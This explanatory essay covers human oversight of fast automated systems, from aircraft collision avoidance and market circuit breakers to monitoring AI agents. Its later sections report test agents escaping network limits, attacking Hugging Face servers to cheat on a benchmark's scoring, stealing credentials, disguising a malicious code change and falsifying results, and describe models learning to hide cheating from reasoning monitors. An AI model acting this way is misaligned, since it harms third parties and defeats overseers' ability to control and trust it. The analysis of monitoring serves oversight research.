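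Other air forces are adopting the system slowly. Israel plans to install it, and the US Navy is about to begin, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16 that did not have the system, and it then asked for faster installation. Older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need new wiring and a special computer, so Taiwan may not finish until 2028, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*.

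### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Pilots on a collision course have to coordinate, unlike a pilot avoiding the ground, because if both climb or both descend, they may still collide. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger, could not reach him.

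| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The crews had enough time to avoid the collision, but not to work out which instruction took priority. German investigators found that the international rules, national rules and manufacturers' manuals on priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. In questionnaires published in 1993, pilots had reported deliberately not following about a quarter of TCAS instructions to manoeuvre. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had also narrowly missed each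 other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This takes a choice away from pilots, but if one crew uses its own judgement, the other crew's correct manoeuvre may become dangerous. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, people had plenty of time to decide which instruction pilots should follow and how many controllers to put on the night shift. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company over the accident, three of them managers.

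### Pausing a market

Some processes can be paused to give people time to think. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. These pauses are long enough for people to read the news and check their programs. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash was long enough only for programs and a few quick traders to respond.

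A pause can also make people sell sooner, because they fear being unable to sell later. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and ended trading for the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour, and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator dropped the rule after four trading days. The two limits were so close that traders had good reason to hurry once the market reached the first. In the United States, where the limits are further apart, the market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, and an industry working group found no significant rush of this kind.

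Pausing trading in one share can also make a fund that holds it harder to value. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. Traders couldn't easily tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

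In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a permanent way to slow trading. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a tiny advantage in speed can decide who makes a profit. Suppose ten equally fast firms see news that makes one firm's offer to sell too cheap. That firm rushes to cancel it while the other nine rush to buy, and it gets there first only one time in ten. To cover such losses, it has to offer everyone worse prices.

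The three economists studied price gaps between the E-mini contract in Chicago and a New York fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the average profit from each gap hardly changed, even though firms were spending more on speed. One company had spent about 300 million dollars on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

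Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for perhaps 100 milliseconds and then match them all at a single price. If one firm is faster than its rivals by δ and auctions take place every τ, its speed helps only when news arrives in the last δ before an auction, which is a share of

δ / τ

of the time. An advantage of 0.1 milliseconds would matter a thousandth of the time. Otherwise every firm could respond before the auction, and the one offering the best price would win.

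Critics point out that the cost of trading fell as fast trading spread. Budish and colleagues attribute this to cheaper computing, not to competition over milliseconds. Another objection is that an exchange that switched to auctions on its own might lose customers to exchanges that still traded continuously. Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu showed in a 2017 model that slower trading is better when information, such as company results, arrives on a schedule, but that faster trading can be better when it arrives unpredictably.

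Later evidence supports the claim that speed races are costly. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill studied London Stock Exchange records, including orders that arrived too late, and found about one race a minute in each of the largest British shares. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, which would save about 5 billion dollars a year if the results held for stock markets worldwide. These findings don't prove that auctions are the best remedy.

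People take more than 200 milliseconds to react to even the simplest signal, so they could not approve each trade in the auctions, which would run every 100 milliseconds. But the auctions would make being a few milliseconds faster less valuable, so programs could spend more time on checks.

### European rules for trading programs

The European Union instead lets firms trade at full speed, but since January 2018 it has required them to monitor their trading programs and be able to stop them. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the triggering event. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel some or all of their waiting orders.

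At Knight Capital, the unwanted position grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second. An alert after five seconds would have come after 12.5 million dollars of trades, and every ten seconds people then took to respond would have added another 25 million. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, and Knight's staff did not know at first what to switch off.

Rules that require automatic controls are more useful for a failure that fast. Before a firm sends an order, its systems must check the order's price, size and value, and block it if it breaks the firm's limits. The firm must also limit how many times a program can repeat a strategy. The program stops when it reaches that limit, and only a designated member of staff can switch it back on.

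### Keeping the slower decisions

The decision to restart a program is a good one to leave to a person, because a stopped program does little further harm while someone investigates. In a cyberattack, software can isolate a laptop within seconds, and an analyst can decide an hour later whether to reconnect it. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges took some hours to decide which trades to cancel. They cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from earlier prices, and no one could have chosen a fair cut-off while prices were still falling.

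This division works best when people can reverse the automatic action. They can cancel a trade the same evening, but they can't undo a passenger jet's descent into another aircraft. If the action is irreversible and there is no time to ask a person, people have to make the decision beforehand and test it, as they did with Auto GCAS.

### Who pays for a delay

A delay often harms people other than those who order it. During a trading halt, a fund that has to repay its investors can't sell, while the exchange loses only some fees. Auctions would make ordinary investors wait a fraction of a second, which few would notice, but would take income from firms that have spent heavily on speed. When a security company releases an update in stages, the last customers to receive it stay exposed the longest. A fair decision about delay should involve the people who have to wait and compare their losses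 with the harm that a mistake made without the delay would do.

### When a human veto is real

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some automatic systems. But a person who can't use their veto in practice may only take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. To have a real veto, a person needs enough time, good evidence, the authority to say no and a safe default if they don't answer.

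The time allowed for a decision has to cover waiting in a queue as well as thinking, so there must be enough people to keep up with the proposals. It also has to be long enough for slower people, not just the average person.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew in Kuwait had time to make a decision but poor evidence to base it on. Their system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They shot it down, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the jet's identification signal had probably failed and that the crew lacked equipment to share information with their headquarters. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. Even with good evidence, people may approve an automatic system's bad proposals if bad ones are rare, just as searchers miss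 rare targets.

Authority has to be clear before an emergency, and at Überlingen it wasn't. People also need to know that they won't be punished for a reasonable decision to stop that turns out to be unnecessary. A plant operator who expects trouble for losing a day's production may keep a failing unit running.

A mistake at Citigroup in May 2022 shows why the default matters. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The remaining $189 billion went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A safer system would have rejected the whole order, so that someone had to enter it again correctly.

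Doing nothing is a safe default for a share order, and shutting down is usually safe for a gas vessel. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers have to choose the action that leaves people the most options afterwards. Auto GCAS levels the wings, gets the aircraft clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot, who can decide what to do next.

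## How can AI agents be monitored at the speed they work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. It might find a bug in a program, rewrite the code and test the result. Many agents ask their user to approve risky steps. One person can review one agent's requests on a short task, but a company may run thousands of agents at once.

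### More than anyone can read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

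Roughly 63,000 of the items were messages. If each has 40 words, reading them at 238 words a minute takes

63,000 × 40 / 238 ≈ 10,600 minutes, or 176 hours.

A person reading for eight hours a day would need 22 days to read what the agents wrote in five.

The agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions, are far longer. METR received about 1,300 of them, many containing several million tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, each would take 52 hours to read, and the whole set would take one person about 34 working years. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had other AI agents do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 worth of computing.

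Fewer actions reached Hugging Face itself. The company reconstructed about 17,600, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Spending a minute on each would have required five or six analysts on duty around the clock. They would also have had to pick these actions out from all the ordinary activity on the company's servers.

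### What constant approval does to people

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent asks for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests carefully, a problem they call approval fatigue. The user's skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators, and mistakes become harder to spot. Developers may then treat each approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on those approvals. The agent would learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept, which would make its mistakes harder to catch.

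The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. This could be a sign of approval fatigue, but most of the requests may have deserved approval. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

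They cite brain recordings as evidence for the loss of skill. The recordings showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they did not measure skill, and writing an essay is not the same as supervising an agent. A study of Polish endoscopy clinics by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more relevant. After the clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too.

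A direct test would compare how many of an agent's mistakes the same people catch before and after months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a test, and they present the effect on training only as a possibility. Approval fatigue is well supported, especially given how often people miss rare targets in other work. Lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is plausible but unproven.

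Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user only has to judge a page, while an agent's user authorises actions and has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That shows the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. The second objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. The third is that better-trained agents will need no supervision. They answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that current rules require supervision anyway.

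Their proposed remedies include rotating supervisors, letting them review a finished batch of work instead of every step, and having them write down their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could also plant known mistakes in an agent's work. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their detection rate is about 80 per cent, give or take 11 points. An approval rate doesn't measure this. Planted mistakes may also help people stay alert, since short bursts of common targets helped searchers find rare ones. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring supervisors this way is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

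### Limits, checks and alarms

Developers use several automatic controls so that fewer decisions reach a person. The first, set before an agent starts, limits what it can do. An agent can run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, with only the passwords its task requires. These limits don't depend on reacting quickly, but an agent may find a flaw in them. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network restrictions around high-risk agents, so that a flaw in one is not enough to let an agent out.

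A second control checks each risky action before the agent carries it out. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, another model can review actions that need extra permission, then block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI didn't publish how often the reviewer flags harmless actions, which would interrupt ordinary work.

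Anthropic published error rates for a check on agents' actions in Claude Code. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. At those rates, if a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, the check would wrongly block about 400 ordinary actions and miss about 17 harmful ones.

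Harmful actions blocked: 100 × 0.83 = 83.

Harmless actions blocked: 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400.

About five in six blocks would be mistaken, and 17 harmful actions would get through. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 10 to 30 per cent. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way. If each of the 483 blocks took a person five minutes, though, the company would need five people working full time. Anthropic's program therefore involves the user only after repeated blocks.

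Some harm is visible only across several steps. An agent's job may include reading a file of passwords or sending data to another server, but the two together may be theft. A third kind of control checks a whole sequence of actions, often along with the agent's written reasoning. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such monitors on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A monitor given the reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one given only the actions caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning. Developers therefore have to choose between using the reasoning to train a model and relying on it to catch misbehaviour.

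Even a monitor that reads everything one agent writes can miss what a group is doing. At OpenAI, agents in separate tests shared passwords and divided up the work of an attack, so no single transcript contained all of it. A monitor would have had to compare transcripts or watch the server the agents used to communicate.

The last control is to call a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the average pace of 11 July, the agents at Hugging Face would have taken about 320 actions in that hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

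For serious alerts this is a sensible default, because stopping a test does little harm. But it won't help if alerts arrive faster than staff can investigate them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that supervision of many agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### The attack on Hugging Face

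The Hugging Face incident shows how these controls work when agents move quickly. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

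The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except that METR gives the date on which Hugging Face cut off access.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get round a block on internet access; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security monitor alerts OpenAI to network scanning; staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
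| 5 July | After a server fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
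| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks new ExploitGym tests |

skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's own account that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week" and credits much of the detection to its own AI. This timing suggests Hugging Face noticed the attack on 12 or 13 July, one to two and a half days after the first disclosure of data.

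OpenAI took much longer. Its alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the first disclosure and six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. Even then, the alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began to stop the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of the machines that ran the tests. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

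Neither company could see the whole attack. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

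Several controls failed or were missing. The limits on internet access failed in May and again in July. The checks OpenAI uses in its products were not running in these tests, and its monitors of agents' reasoning mostly covered agents its staff used for programming.

The security monitor raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Responders repaired the server on 5 July, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

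Human reaction time was therefore not the main problem at OpenAI. Even after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, 76 hours passed before Hugging Face's server disclosed any data, which was plenty of time to stop a test. Hugging Face had only 26 minutes after the first disclosure to stop the agents from posting its passwords to their message board.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and because a monitor that paged staff constantly would also have caught the attack. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. This new rule may matter more than the monitor. Under it, staff would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if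 OpenAI had classed the alert as that serious.

Safety controls also hindered the defenders. According to Elastic, a security software company, commercial AI models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the evidence contained attack code, so Hugging Face used its own AI tools instead. Companies that may need to investigate an attack should therefore arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

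### Monitors that share the agents' mistakes

METR's investigators used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that the AI readers often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

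Suppose a company uses two monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in 100 harmful actions gets past both, but if the second misses half of the actions that the first missed, 5 in 100 do. Two copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may also let a harmful action through because the agent's output justifies it.

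Agents can also tamper with the records a monitor reads. METR found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, and its automatic search missed some others. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different logs or tests, but METR found the falsified results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so a monitor that relies on such transcripts can be misled.

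A monitoring model from another developer should be less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, although models trained on similar text may still share some. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the model that checks its actions, so that a persuasive explanation can't win approval for them. This may make the checker less accurate, since Baker and colleagues caught more cheating when their monitor could read the agent's reasoning. A developer can run one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate when their results differ.

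The most independent evidence of what an agent did comes from systems it can't alter. A network device can record every connection without relying on the agent's account. A simple rule can set off an alarm on any connection to an unapproved address, even if the agent argues that the connection is harmless. People still need to read some transcripts to find out what the automatic readers miss.

### What European law asks of human overseers

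Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output and guard against trusting it too much. They must also be able to override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

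*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, as well as systems for eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary programming agent. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

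The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Companies also need a technical standard that explains how to meet Article 14, but it was still a working draft in April 2026.

A common objection is that the named overseer may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Suppose a company's agents screen 10,000 job applications a day while one employee oversees them. At two minutes each, the employee can check 240 in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 per cent. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the employee almost certainly never saw the case, but the company's records name them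 as the overseer.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, however. It asks for oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single decisions from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and correct the system. The employee could check a random sample. If 2 per cent of all decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 240 contains at least one wrong decision is

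1 − 0.98²⁴⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance that a sample includes one falls to about 2 per cent a day. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault quickly, but catching a rare and serious one requires an automatic check on every application.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Sampling addresses part of that criticism where harm builds up slowly and the company can reverse it, for example by reconsidering rejected applicants. It does not help when an agent can do irreversible harm within minutes. Before starting such an agent, the company has to restrict what it can do, and the person responsible for oversight needs the authority to refuse to run it without those restrictions.
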